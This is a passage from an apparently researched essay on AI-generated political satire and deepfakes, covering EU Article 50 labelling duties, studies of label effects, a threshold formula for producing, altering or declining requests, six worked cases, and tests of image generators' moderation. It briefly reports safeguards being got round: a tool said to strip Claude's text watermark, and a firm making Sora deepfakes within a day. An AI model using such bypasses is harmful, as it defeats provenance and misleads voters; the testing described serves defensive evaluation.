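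Article 50(4) sets a lighter duty for satire. When a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer still has to disclose it, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". To be "evidently" satirical, a piece must be recognisable as satire to its viewers, and the Commission excludes anything ambiguous. It suggests looking at the style (irony or exaggeration, for example), the place of publication and what the audience expects. If a piece mixes information with comedy, the ordinary labelling rule applies.

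A piece can look authentic enough to be a deepfake and still be evidently satirical. The Harris parody ad, for example, used a convincing voice to say ridiculous things. The rule is hardest on deadpan comedians, because a piece needs the full label if nothing in it gives the joke away, and they don't want that label.

Written satire comes under a different part of Article 50(4), because the definition of a deepfake doesn't cover text. Deployers must label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. None of the Commission's examples is satirical, so it is unclear how this rule applies to a fake news story about Alder. The Commission expects the reviewer to at least check the facts, which is hard to apply to satire because it includes false claims on purpose.

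Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. A later amendment, part of the AI Omnibus package, gave providers until December 2 to add machine-readable marks if their systems were already on the market in August. It didn't postpone the duty to label deepfakes, though deployers don't have to label any they made before August 2. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small businesses.

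### Placing a label without spoiling the work

The code of practice is voluntary and the guidelines aren't binding. But according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for showing compliance. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show compliance another way.

Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories to the code agree to put an icon or label where people will notice it immediately, and to embed it in the content unless the platform can display it on top. Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* reported that the code suggests the top-right corner, and that in a video the label has to appear at the start and again after any advertising break.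 The EU offers free icons, which worked better in user tests when text accompanied them.

The rules are looser for creative works. Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which reproduces the Commission's summary, says that deployers should embed the icon directly in a deepfake "except for creative works". A comedian could presumably put the disclosure beside the video, so that it doesn't cover anybody's face and spoil the joke. But the same summary says that the icon must remain visible when people download or reshare the content, which is hard to achieve with a label outside the video, where resharing is most likely to remove it.

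A model can avoid the problem by including a small label in the piece. The words "AI parody" in a corner throughout a clip take up much less room than the label California wanted, which would have filled the frame of the Harris video. A label in the closing credits is a poor substitute because deployers have to disclose a deepfake by the time someone first sees it. The European Commission warns that even an opening notice may be inadequate if people are likely to miss the beginning.

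The best time to add a label is when the model makes the piece. The code encourages providers to offer a button that applies one, so that users don't have to add it in another program.

### The complaint that marking punishes honest users

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would watermark text written by Claude, and many users were furious. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, argued that the EU law addresses a threat that never really materialised and will burden people who use AI properly. A watermark shows only whether somebody used AI. A writer who asked Claude to tidy a draft may get the same mark as one who asked it to write the whole thing, and people who dislike AI can use the mark to accuse both of cheating. A developer, Guillaume Meyer, soon released a tool that he said would remove the watermark.

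Edwards replied that Anthropic had been open about the limits of its watermark, which indicates only that Claude may have processed the text. If other people read more into it, she thought social norms were at fault, not Anthropic. She also thought it reasonable not to separate fully generated text from text that Claude had helped with, because people constantly edit, merge and reformat what they write. But she also had doubts about compulsory marking, because she expected ordinary people to leave the marks in place and unscrupulous people to get around them.

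The complaint about watermarks is weaker for political satire than for novels. A novelist may lose readers who discover a watermark, but few people will think less of a picture of Alder on a dinosaur because a computer drew it. The watermark is also invisible, so it doesn't interfere with the joke. It becomes a real burden only if platforms start acting on it.

### Whether labels change what people believe

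Researchers at Mozilla were sceptical of visible labels early on. *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024) noted that these labels depend on the viewer's perception and motivation, and that bad actors can easily avoid using them. Experiments probably make labels look more effective than they are, because participants are paid to look at the screen, while someone scrolling through a feed on a bus may not look at the label at all.

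People who do notice a label tend to believe the picture less. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews earlier research, including an experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels generally reduced belief in AI-generated images. It also notes that all of the images in that experiment were misleading, so the experiment couldn't show how labels affect harmless AI images or false stories illustrated with real photos.

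The wording of a label also matters. In another study it covers, people correctly associated "AI Generated" with content made by AI, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that somebody was trying to mislead them. A satirist forced to use either of those words would be falsely telling viewers that the work was meant to mislead them.

Labeling some items can also affect how people see the unlabeled ones. In a 2020 experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, people who saw no warnings were willing to share about 30% of false headlines. People who saw warnings on some of the false headlines were willing to share only 16% of those, but 36% of the false headlines without a warning. Presumably they assumed that somebody had checked the rest. The effect may be smaller for "AI-generated" labels, which make a milder claim than a warning that a story is false, but it is still a reason for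 a company not to suggest that it labels every fake.

Labels do much less to stop persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policy. They told some people that AI had written the message, told others that a person had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. In the 2025 version of the paper, 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it, but the researchers found no evidence that labelling a message as AI-written significantly changed its effect on people's opinions.

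This result isn't surprising, since an argument can be good or bad whoever wrote it. The study doesn't show that labels on deepfakes are useless, because a recording's force comes from the belief that the event took place. The result is more worrying for ads like the one with James Talarico's invented monologue, which may influence even viewers who know that AI made it.

### How disclaimers affect the candidates who use them

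Campaigns have a practical reason to leave labels off. In 2024 Scott Babwah Brennen and his colleagues at New York University showed more than 1,000 people political ads from fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers. "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI", the researchers told Marketplace (*AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, 2024). Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* reported that people rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads had a disclaimer. Attack ads did the most damage to the attacker, and people trusted the target more than the attacker.

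The candidates were invented, so participants had no long-standing loyalty to them. Loyal supporters of a real politician might react less strongly. Participants from both parties still wanted a disclaimer whenever an ad used AI, even for something harmless.

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants later tested disclaimers on real and fake videos. Viewers became more distrustful even when the ad contained no AI-made material, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Political consultants make campaign ads, so they have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it fits what Brennen's team found.

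Both results help explain why so many campaign videos in the 2026 midterms had no disclosure. Labelling an ad hurts the candidate who runs it, and a candidate who leaves the label off may face no consequences. The consultants' result also suggests that somebody could make voters doubt a genuine recording of Alder by putting an AI label on it, which labelling laws don't seem to anticipate.

Satirists have less to lose from a label than candidates do, since they aren't asking for votes. They would probably also prefer a label that says "satire" to one that says "AI-generated". No published experiment appears to compare the two on the same political deepfake. The closest is a 2019 study by Garrett and Poulsen, who tested different flags on false political posts. They found that a notice saying the publisher described itself as humorous reduced belief more than warnings from fact-checkers or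 other users. Their first experiment had only 218 participants and used Facebook posts, not video. Still, the result makes sense, because a "satire" label means the event didn't happen, whereas "AI-generated" content could depict a real one.

### When a model should add one

A model should first imagine the piece without its label. If a viewer who took it as fact would be misled only about something minor, a label can be enough. Suppose a user wants a realistic photo of Alder fishing in a pothole outside the capitol. Some people might think she had really posed for it, but that mistake would do her little harm, so the model can make the picture with "Parody, made with AI" lettered across the water. The label should go there rather than in an empty margin because cropping it out would also remove most of the pothole.

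A label isn't enough when a piece would do serious damage without it. A lifelike video of Alder withdrawing from her race remains dangerous with "parody" in the corner, because somebody can remove the word in a few seconds and post the video on the morning of the election. The same is true of false voting instructions and the phone call about the repair money, where a spoken warning would be just as easy to cut. In these cases the model should change the event into something nobody would believe, or decline.

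Neither the ribbon-cutting cartoon nor the dinosaur needs a visible label. If a company labels every drawing of a politician, people will probably stop reading the labels, including the few that matter. The company can still put invisible marks on everything it generates, because they don't interfere with the joke.

Users will sometimes ask the model to remove a label. It can agree if the piece is an obvious cartoon and the label was only a courtesy. It should refuse if the label was the reason it agreed to make the piece. It should also tell a user in Europe who publishes deepfakes professionally that the law may require a label.

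## Working through six requests

A model asked for a piece about a politician can make it as requested, make it with a label, change it or decline. To choose, it can work through the questions about the person, the claimed event and the harm, in that order. A short formula helps when a good joke might also mislead people.

### The procedure and its threshold

The model first identifies the person, because some depictions are ruled out whatever viewers would believe. For example, it shouldn't make a sexual picture of Governor Alder or put her young son in a cartoon. It then describes each claimed event in one sentence. Before deciding, it estimates how many viewers would believe each event if they saw the piece without its caption, and how much harm would follow if they did.

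Let p be the chance that a viewer takes the piece as fact, D the cost of deceiving that viewer, and V the value of the satire to a viewer who gets the joke. A deceived viewer gets no satire, so the expected cost is p × D and the expected value is (1 − p) × V. The model should produce the piece as asked when

p × D < (1 − p) × V

Adding p × V to both sides gives p × (V + D) < V, which is the same as

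p < V / (V + D)

If D is nine times V, the threshold is V / 10V, or 10%. If D equals V, it is 50%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure a joke about potholes and a lost vote in the same units. The formula is still useful because it shows how much weight a rule gives each kind of error. A company that refuses any piece with a 2% chance of fooling a viewer is treating one deception as 49 times as important as one joke, and should be willing to defend that figure.

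The size of the audience mostly doesn't matter, because a larger audience increases the harm and the value in proportion. It matters more when a few people who believe the depiction can do a lot of damage, for example if a hundred people stay home from an election decided by ninety votes.

Changing a piece often works better than refusing it. Suppose that 30% of viewers would believe the photo of Alder asleep at a budget hearing, and that D is nine times V. Making it as asked gains 0.7V and loses 2.7V, a net loss of 2V, while declining gains and loses nothing. If the model adds a nightcap and a teddy bear, p falls to 5%, but the joke becomes less dry and loses a fifth of its value. The altered picture gains 0.76V and loses 0.45V, a net gain of 0.31V.

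Alteration isn't always enough. If D were 99 times V, the same nightcap would still leave a net loss of more than 4V, so the model would have to change the event itself or decline.

The formula counts only the harm that comes from belief, but deepfakes can hurt a politician even when viewers don't believe them. In the American and Dutch experiment that PsyPost covered, seeing a deepfake twice did more damage to the politician's reputation among Americans than seeing it once, but it didn't make the claims more believable. Most of the damage was temporary. A company shouldn't add this damage to D, because effective cartoons also hurt reputations and its model would start refusing them.

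### Politicians who call real evidence fake

Realistic fakes can also help a politician caught on a genuine recording, because the politician can call it a fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". In September 2025 a reporter asked Donald Trump about footage of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. Trump said it was AI, although a White House official had told Time magazine that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI" (Tuquero, *The AI president*, 2025).

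Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether this tactic works. In five experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed in most cases by an invented response from the politician. Claiming that the story was misinformation or a deepfake won more support than apologising or staying silent. In one experiment, 44% of people who had only read about the scandal said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read the false claim of misinformation (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024, in the commentary *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*).

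The tactic mostly failed when participants had watched the scandal on video. It also wasn't clearly more effective than an ordinary denial, which politicians could always make, so the liar's dividend may depend less on deepfakes than people assume.

The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, when convincing fake video was rarer, and newer evidence is less reassuring. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed people real video of a potentially scandalous incident, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. People who got the false claim thought the politician a better leader than those who got the apology did. The study was small, with more than 180 participants according to Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming*. It compared the false claim only with an apology, so the difference may just mean that apologising makes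 politicians look weak.

Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, worries more about false denials than about people falling for fakes, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). The experiments don't settle that, but they justify a modest addition to D for realistic pieces. The addition should be larger when a piece imitates the evidence that reporters use to expose wrongdoing, such as a leaked letter or a secret recording. If a fake call about Alder's repair money circulates in March and a genuine one surfaces in May, she can dismiss the genuine one as another fake, an excuse that a cartoon would not have given her.

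A realistic fake adds a little to public doubt even when everybody knows it is fake, because it reminds them what the technology can do. But one more fake adds so little that assigning all the harm to D is a tolerable simplification.

### Rough numbers for the six requests

The percentages below are guesses. Anyone who disagrees with one can replace it and see whether the decision changes.

| Request | p as asked | D compared with V | Threshold | Decision |
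|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing of a president as a baby | Under 1% | Equal | 50% | Produce |
| Video of Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero | 10% | 4 times | 20% | Decline the costume on other grounds |
| Video of Chuck Schumer saying words he gave to a reporter | 60% | Equal | 50% | Alter |
| Video of James Talarico giving an invented monologue | 50% | 9 times | 10% | Decline the monologue, offer alternatives |
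| Spoof press release from a governor | 25% | 4 times | 20% | Alter |
| Cloned voice giving a false voting date | 30% | 99 times | 1% | Decline |

### A president drawn as a baby

Suppose a user wants an ink drawing of the current president as a baby in a nappy, throwing a rattle at a treaty. The model should draw it. It may be useful to ask which treaty the user has in mind, but the drawing doesn't need a label or a paragraph about respecting all viewpoints. It is an obvious caricature, like the six-metre balloon of Trump as a furious orange baby that protesters flew in London in 2018. The model should draw a Democratic president this way just as readily.

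The nappy is the best argument against the drawing, but it isn't a strong enough one. If opponents are already saying that an elderly president can't look after himself, some viewers could take the nappy as a claim about his health, much as banknotes in a handbag can suggest a bribe. But babies in political cartoons usually stand for tantrums, and a rattle flying at a treaty makes that meaning hard to miss.

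If the user adds a named doctor, a date and a summit at which the president supposedly needed changing, the model should leave those details out because they turn a joke about temper into a medical allegation. It should also refuse to make a faded "family snapshot" of the president as a toddler in a Klan robe. That picture also shows the president as a small child, but people could mistake it for a real family photo.

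### Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero

On September 29, 2025, Trump met the Democratic leaders in Congress, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, but they reached no deal to keep the government open. Hours later he posted a 35-second video of the two men. According to States Newsroom's *Fake video of Dem leaders posted by Trump draws fire* (2025), the video was set outside the White House, where they had spoken to reporters after the meeting.

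In the video, Jeffries stands silently in a sombrero and a moustache while mariachi music plays. A fake Schumer says "Nobody likes Democrats anymore", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Jeffries's criticism of Trump's AI video sparks another video*, and adds that free health care might persuade "illegal aliens" to vote for the party. According to Tuquero, the video had 19,400 reshares by late October, the most of any AI post on Trump's Truth Social account since his return to office. Jeffries called it "racist and fake", and Trump answered with a second video.

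Few viewers would have believed that Jeffries dressed like that for the press. Schumer's speech is also a confession that no party leader would make, although the line about health care is riskier because it matched what many Republicans already thought about Democrats, and somebody could share the audio alone. Still, the video as a whole probably falls below a 20% threshold, so a rule based only on deception would let the model make it.

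The costume is the better reason to decline. Jeffries is a Black politician from Brooklyn, and the hat, moustache and music ridicule him by portraying him as Mexican. This uses an ethnic group as an insult, which falls under the flat limit on racial degradation. The model can still help make the political point, and might reply: "I'll leave out the sombrero and the mariachi music, because they make Mexicans the joke. I can draw the two of them handing out free insurance cards from an ice-cream van while the lights go off in the Capitol." Tuquero calls the underlying charge about health care false. But viewers are likely to see the van as an exaggerated attack on a policy, and cartoonists have always made unfair attacks.

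A defender of the video could point out that "demeaning" is no easier to define than "outrageous", the test the Supreme Court rejected in Falwell's case. One Republican senator called the video hilarious, according to Straight Arrow News' *Trump posts AI video falsely showing Schumer, Jeffries denigrating Democrats*. A rule against sombreros would also be silly, because a comedian needs the hat to mock a candidate who puts one on to court Latino voters.

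The last example suggests a workable distinction, based on whether the joke is about something the person did. The pandering sketch mocks the candidate's behaviour, while the hat in Trump's video has nothing to do with anything Jeffries did. Some people will still disagree about where a particular joke falls, and the distinction can't settle that. A company that adopts this limit is making a moral choice and should say so.

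### Chuck Schumer saying what he had already said

During the shutdown that followed, Schumer told the politics site Punchbowl News, "Every day gets better for us." He explained that Democrats had expected health care to become the central issue and had prepared for it. Punchbowl published the remark on October 9 as text, without audio or video.

On October 17 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, released a 30-second video in which an AI-made Schumer repeats the sentence and grins. WUFT's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) described a small, transparent "AI GENERATED" mark in the bottom corner. YouTube added its own label.

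The committee defended the video by saying, "These are Chuck Schumer's own words". This is a good defence, because a viewer who takes the video as real will believe that Schumer said the sentence, and he did. Actors read transcripts in documentaries, and newspapers routinely shorten quotations. This is a reason to set D low, perhaps no higher than V.

The video fails even then, because almost nothing in it would make a viewer doubt it. In the experiment with the fake Elizabeth Warren, 42% of viewers believed a 2020 deepfake with invented lines. A much better fake with a real quotation could easily convince more than 50%. The false part also matters to the ad, because the committee invented the grin and the repetition to make voters conclude that Schumer is enjoying a crisis.

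Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, told NPR (in a report republished by WUFT) that the committee could have put the quotation over a picture of Schumer, as campaigns often do. The model should offer that, with the date and the source, since the committee would lose very little. If the user wants something funnier, the model can draw Schumer in a deckchair outside a locked national park with the same words above him. It could say, "The quote is real, but there is no footage of him saying it. I'll put his words on a drawing so that people can check them."

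The usual way to make a deepfake safe is to make it absurd, but an absurd video of Schumer could lead viewers to assume that his real quotation is invented too. He would then escape responsibility for something he said. Showing the quotation as text with its date avoids this.

### James Talarico's invented sermon

In March 2026 the same committee went further with James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Dale described its 85-second ad in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*. In the ad, a lifelike deepfake of Talarico reads out his old tweets and adds admiring asides such as "oh, this one is so touching". The tweets were real, but there is no evidence that Talarico made the asides. A source familiar with the committee's thinking defended the tweets and had no comment on the rest.

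Ken Paxton's campaign released its own ad, "King James", the one with the crayon and the Bible, in September. Its monologue mixes things Talarico said with things he didn't, as The Advocate reported in *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026).

| In the ad | What Talarico had said |
|---|---|
| "In the beginning, God was nonbinary" | That God is nonbinary, by which he later said he meant that God transcends gender |
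| God created six genders | Remarks in a 2021 debate about variations in chromosomes and the complexity of biological sex |
| He is "a Christian who hates Christianity" | The same phrase, followed by an explanation of why Jesus' teachings kept bringing him back |

The claimed event is that Talarico delivered this sermon. Many viewers would believe it, because the lines are close both to what he believes and to what his opponents think he believes. It would also seriously harm him in a close race. D is nine times V, so the monologue is far over the threshold, and the crayon doesn't change that.

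Paxton's supporters had an argument for the ad. Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026) praised it for using comments that Talarico had actually made. Candidates often paraphrase each other unfairly, and a politician who has said that God is nonbinary should expect a rival to bring it up. Talarico also had the chance to answer the ad and did so.

But when a rival paraphrases a candidate, voters hear the rival and can allow for bias. In this ad they seem to hear Talarico himself, and they can't tell which lines are his. Even Blaze Media called the monologue "fictional". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes on their own. If she is right, an honest ad would have served the campaign at least as well.

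So the model should decline to write or film the sermon and offer two alternatives. It could say, "I can't have a lifelike Talarico say lines he didn't say. I can set out his real remarks with dates and enough context to follow them, or write a musical number that nobody would take for a speech." The musical number has a precedent. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes how a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, dressed an AI-made Talarico as Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music* and gave him new words to "My Favorite Things". The song distorts his positions and many people will find it cruel, but hardly anyone would think he had performed it.

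Texas law makes some deceptive political videos a crime, but only in the 30 days before an election. Paxton's ad came out almost two months before the vote, so the law would not have settled how the model should respond.

### A spoof press release

Suppose a user asks for a press release on Governor Alder's letterhead announcing that counties that voted against her will get no road repairs until after the next election. The document could deceive people even without video or a cloned voice, though a model might allow it as creative writing if it doesn't examine the request carefully. Text fooled as many people as video in the Warren experiment, and forged documents may increase the liar's dividend more than forged footage does.

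Alder's opponents would find this announcement quite believable, and a local reporter might too. The piece is only slightly over the threshold, so a modest change is enough. The model can keep the letterhead style, stiff quotations and "for immediate release" line, but change what Alder announces. The headline could be "Governor Alder Awards Opposition Counties Their Own Inland Sea", with a quotation from her about waterfront property values. The joke has to be in the headline because many people will share only that. The model should also replace the real press officer's name and phone number with invented ones, since readers use those details to decide whether a release is genuine.

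The model can reply briefly, "I moved the joke into the headline so that it still works as a screenshot." Most users won't need more explanation.

The user could object that the original was better because it was cruel in a way that Alder might actually be, while an inland sea is a gentler joke. That is a real loss, but the model can reduce it by offering the dry version in a less official form, such as a comic column under the user's own name imagining the governor's next memo.

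Anyone can type a fake press release in ten minutes, so a model that refuses to write one prevents almost nothing. This is another objection to refusing, but the satirist can type one too. If the model's help adds equally little to the forgery and the satire, D and V shrink by the same proportion and the threshold V / (V + D) doesn't change.

### A cloned voice with the wrong voting date

The last request is for a recording in which Alder's cloned voice tells voters that the election has moved from Tuesday to Wednesday. The user says it is a prank for a comedy podcast.

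In a similar real case, on January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that imitated Joe Biden's voice. It told them to save their votes for November, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer was working for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but the Phillips campaign said it knew nothing about the calls. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of suppressing votes and impersonating a candidate.

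A false election date would do even more direct damage than Kramer's message. Anyone who still believes it on election day loses their vote, and no later correction can restore it. If D is 99 times V, the threshold is 1%. More than 1% of people will call almost any claim true in a survey, so in practice this threshold is a ban.

A spoken label doesn't help, because anyone can cut it off. The model also shouldn't try to fix the joke by exaggerating it a little. If Alder postpones the election until the roads are fit to drive on, a tired listener could remember only that she postponed it. The model should keep the true date and put the joke somewhere else, for example by replying, "I can't make a recording with a false voting date in anyone's voice, because people could miss the election. I can write a sketch where the governor reminds everyone to vote on Tuesday and to bring a canoe." A stock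 voice or a human impressionist can perform the sketch.

The most sympathetic reason for making the recording is education. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and an election office might want a convincing example for training its staff. But staff can learn the same lesson from a recording with a stock voice, an invented official and a fictional town, which wouldn't keep anyone from voting if it leaked.

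### What the word "satire" is worth

People who make political fakes often call them satire afterwards. Wack and colleagues noted that this is common for unrealistic attacks, where the label is usually fair. It is also common for other fakes. Paxton's campaign ran an ad in which a fake John Cornyn, his rival in the Republican primary, danced happily with a Democratic congresswoman. Small print at the end called it "satire that does not represent real events", according to Dale. In New York, Democrats complained to election officials that an AI ad for a Republican candidate for governor lacked the required label, and the candidate replied that it was satire, Axios reported. Katherine Ognyanova, a communication professor at Rutgers University, told Tuquero that Trump's AI videos attract attention and that, if asked, he can say they were only a joke.

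The word can be accurate in any of these cases, but anyone can put it in a prompt, and the people who later see the piece never see the prompt. So it shouldn't change p at all.

The word "satire" in a request can reasonably change V a little. A user who asks for satire probably wants something funny, whereas a bare request for "a realistic clip of Alder insulting a voter" may have no satirical value. Suppose the word doubles V, which is a generous adjustment. With D at nine times the original V, the threshold rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. That is enough to allow some borderline pieces, but not Talarico's sermon.

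The word "satire" is most useful as a guide to what the model should offer. When a user asks for satire, the model should assume they want jokes and suggest some. The user's response is better evidence of their intent than the word itself. A satirist may object to the nightcap and the teddy bear but will often accept them or suggest something funnier, while a forger can't accept them because they ruin the forgery. This test is imperfect, because a committed deadpan comedian may also refuse every absurd detail. But it doesn't require the model to interrogate anyone, and it gives honest users a finished joke.

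### Jokes by campaigns and governments

Citizens have traditionally used satire to check the powerful. Hurt and Skeet (2025), in *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies*, object that politicians now use it as a tool of power. One of their examples is an ad by Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Georgia. In it, a fake Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator Collins hoped to replace, says he has only seen a farm on Instagram. Should a model apply stricter limits to Collins than to a comedian?

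People expect announcements from officials, so they are more likely to believe what an official account posts. In September 2025 Trump shared, and later deleted, a fake Fox News segment that showed him promoting "medbeds", imaginary beds that cure diseases. The segment would have been an obvious joke if a comedian had posted it, but because it came from the president's own account, some people could reasonably have believed that the beds were coming.

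A picture's meaning also depends on the power of the person who posts it. In July 2025 Trump posted a video of law enforcement agents handcuffing Barack Obama. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has posted one of Trump and his officials crying in handcuffs. Trump's video is easier to believe and more menacing because he oversees the federal prosecutors and agents who could arrest Obama, while Newsom can't have Trump arrested.

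On the other side, candidates have as much right to be funny as anyone else, and voters learn something from how they use humor. A strict rule for campaigns would also be easy to get around, because an outside group like Citizens for Sanity could make the ad instead. Republican campaigns and committees made 81% of the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project counted, Rogelberg reported, so a rule that singled out campaigns would affect Republicans more and look partisan, even if the company had written it without a party in mind. A model also often lacks information about who is asking.

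The model should use the same formula for everyone but adjust its estimates when it knows who the speaker is. If a user says that a clip will run on a governor's official account, the model should raise its estimate of p, and usually of D as well. This will rule out some realistic pieces that it would have made for a comedy show, but not a drawing of an opponent as an ostrich, which nobody would believe from any account.

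The exception is a government's joke about punishing its critics. If an official asks for a cartoon of a named journalist behind bars, p may be close to zero, but the journalist has good reason to read the cartoon as a threat. The model should refuse the request under the flat limit on threats, although it could draw the official behind bars if the journalist asked.

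## Testing a rule for both kinds of error

The percentages in the six worked examples were guesses. A company can replace them with measurements by sending its model a large set of requests and checking the responses. Journalists, academics and companies have run many tests like this, but most of these tests count only missed deception and can't detect wrongly refused satire.

### Fifteen public figures at a protest

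The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, tech leaders and other well-known people at a protest. *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (Columbia Journalism Review, October 2025) reports that Grok allowed all fifteen and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. Google's Gemini had been one of the strictest until a new release in October, after which it made realistic pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Sora, OpenAI's video app, refused to show anyone who hadn't opted in, but a detection company found a way to make deepfakes with it within a day of its release.

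So the companies had no common rule, and OpenAI had two, saying that realistic video raises greater concerns about deception. The results don't show whose rule was best. Neither refusing nor making a realistic picture of Harris at a protest is clearly a mistake, since the picture could fool people but attending a protest would do her little harm. All the requests were of this kind, so the test measured how permissive each generator was, not whether it could distinguish satire from deception. Adding a request for a cartoon of each person would have helped to test that.

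Grok and Meta AI also tried to depict Zohran Mamdani, but the results didn't look like him. A test should record such failures separately, because the user doesn't receive the satire they asked for even though the model didn't refuse the request.

### Three image generators during the 2024 campaign

The Tow Center tested the generators at a single point in time. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) repeated the same test every week for 18 weeks, from August to the end of November 2024. They took 200 headlines about eight American politicians from reliable and unreliable news sites, and had GPT-4o turn each headline into two differently worded requests for a photograph. They sent all 400 requests to three companies' image generators.

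| Company | Share of requests blocked | How often it blocked the second wording if it blocked the first, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (DALL·E 3) | 17% | 25% |
| Stability AI | 15% | 96% |
| StarryAI | 0% | Not applicable |

OpenAI and Stability AI had similar totals, but when one blocked a request, the other blocked it only about 10% of the time. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the election, when its weekly block rate suddenly rose to about 64%, with no clear change in its policy. The rate stayed high until two weeks after the vote. A tester would therefore have found Stability AI very permissive in mid-October and strict a week or two later.

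OpenAI's consistency was low partly because it automatically rewrote requests before generating images, and only 1% of the rewritten versions still contained a politician's name. A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became one for an unnamed "Caucasian male politician". Removing his name prevents forgeries of Walz but also spoils any joke about him, and a test that counts only blocked requests would record this one as allowed. Greene and colleagues were right to check the rewritten text as well. However, they requested only photographs, so their study can't show how any of the three companies handled cartoons.

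### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce images that break its rules, and counted how many such images would have reached the user. In the political category, 0.35% of the prompts led to an unsafe image, compared with 1.06% for the previous model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, and 0.71% for Flare, another new model.

The percentages fit a set of 282 political prompts, which would make them one, two and three images, and the apparent fall of two-thirds a drop from three images to one. None of the differences is statistically significant. Even if the new model avoided two of the old model's three failures and added none, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided half the time. One failure in 282 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

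More seriously, OpenAI doesn't report how often its model wrongly refused satire. Every prompt was meant to elicit forbidden content, so a model that refused to draw any politician would have scored a perfect 0%. About 90% of the political prompts led to what OpenAI calls a safe image, but that image could be a sharp cartoon or a generic woman beside a puddle. OpenAI's "other" category of content to guard against even includes religious satire.

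Academic benchmarks can have the same fault. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a set of prompts for testing the safety of image generators, includes caricatures and parodies of political leaders among its risky content. A company that used it to measure progress would count a refusal to draw Alder's ribbon-cutting cartoon as a success.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports results for two layers of checks, one on prompts and one on finished images. In the standard mode, an automated grader judged that 685 of 3,112 images broke the rules. The check on finished images caught 87.3% of those, the check on prompts caught 77.2%, and at least one check caught 96.1%. Together they missed 3.9%, compared with the roughly 2.9% expected if their mistakes were independent, so their mistakes overlap slightly more than chance would predict.

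OpenAI trained the slower "thinking" mode to turn a bad request into a safe picture. This mode produced rule-breaking images in 6.7% of attempts, compared with 22% in the standard mode. After all the checks, slightly less than 1% of attempts got through in each mode. So altering requests worked about as well as blocking images here, and presumably more users got a picture, though OpenAI didn't measure whether they liked it.

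### Outside tests before the 2026 midterms

In the spring of 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, asked AI tools for deceptive election content, and every tool produced convincing fakes. The center retested six image generators in October, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company.

That company appears to be OpenAI. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, whereas in the spring it had sometimes produced realistic fakes. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images.

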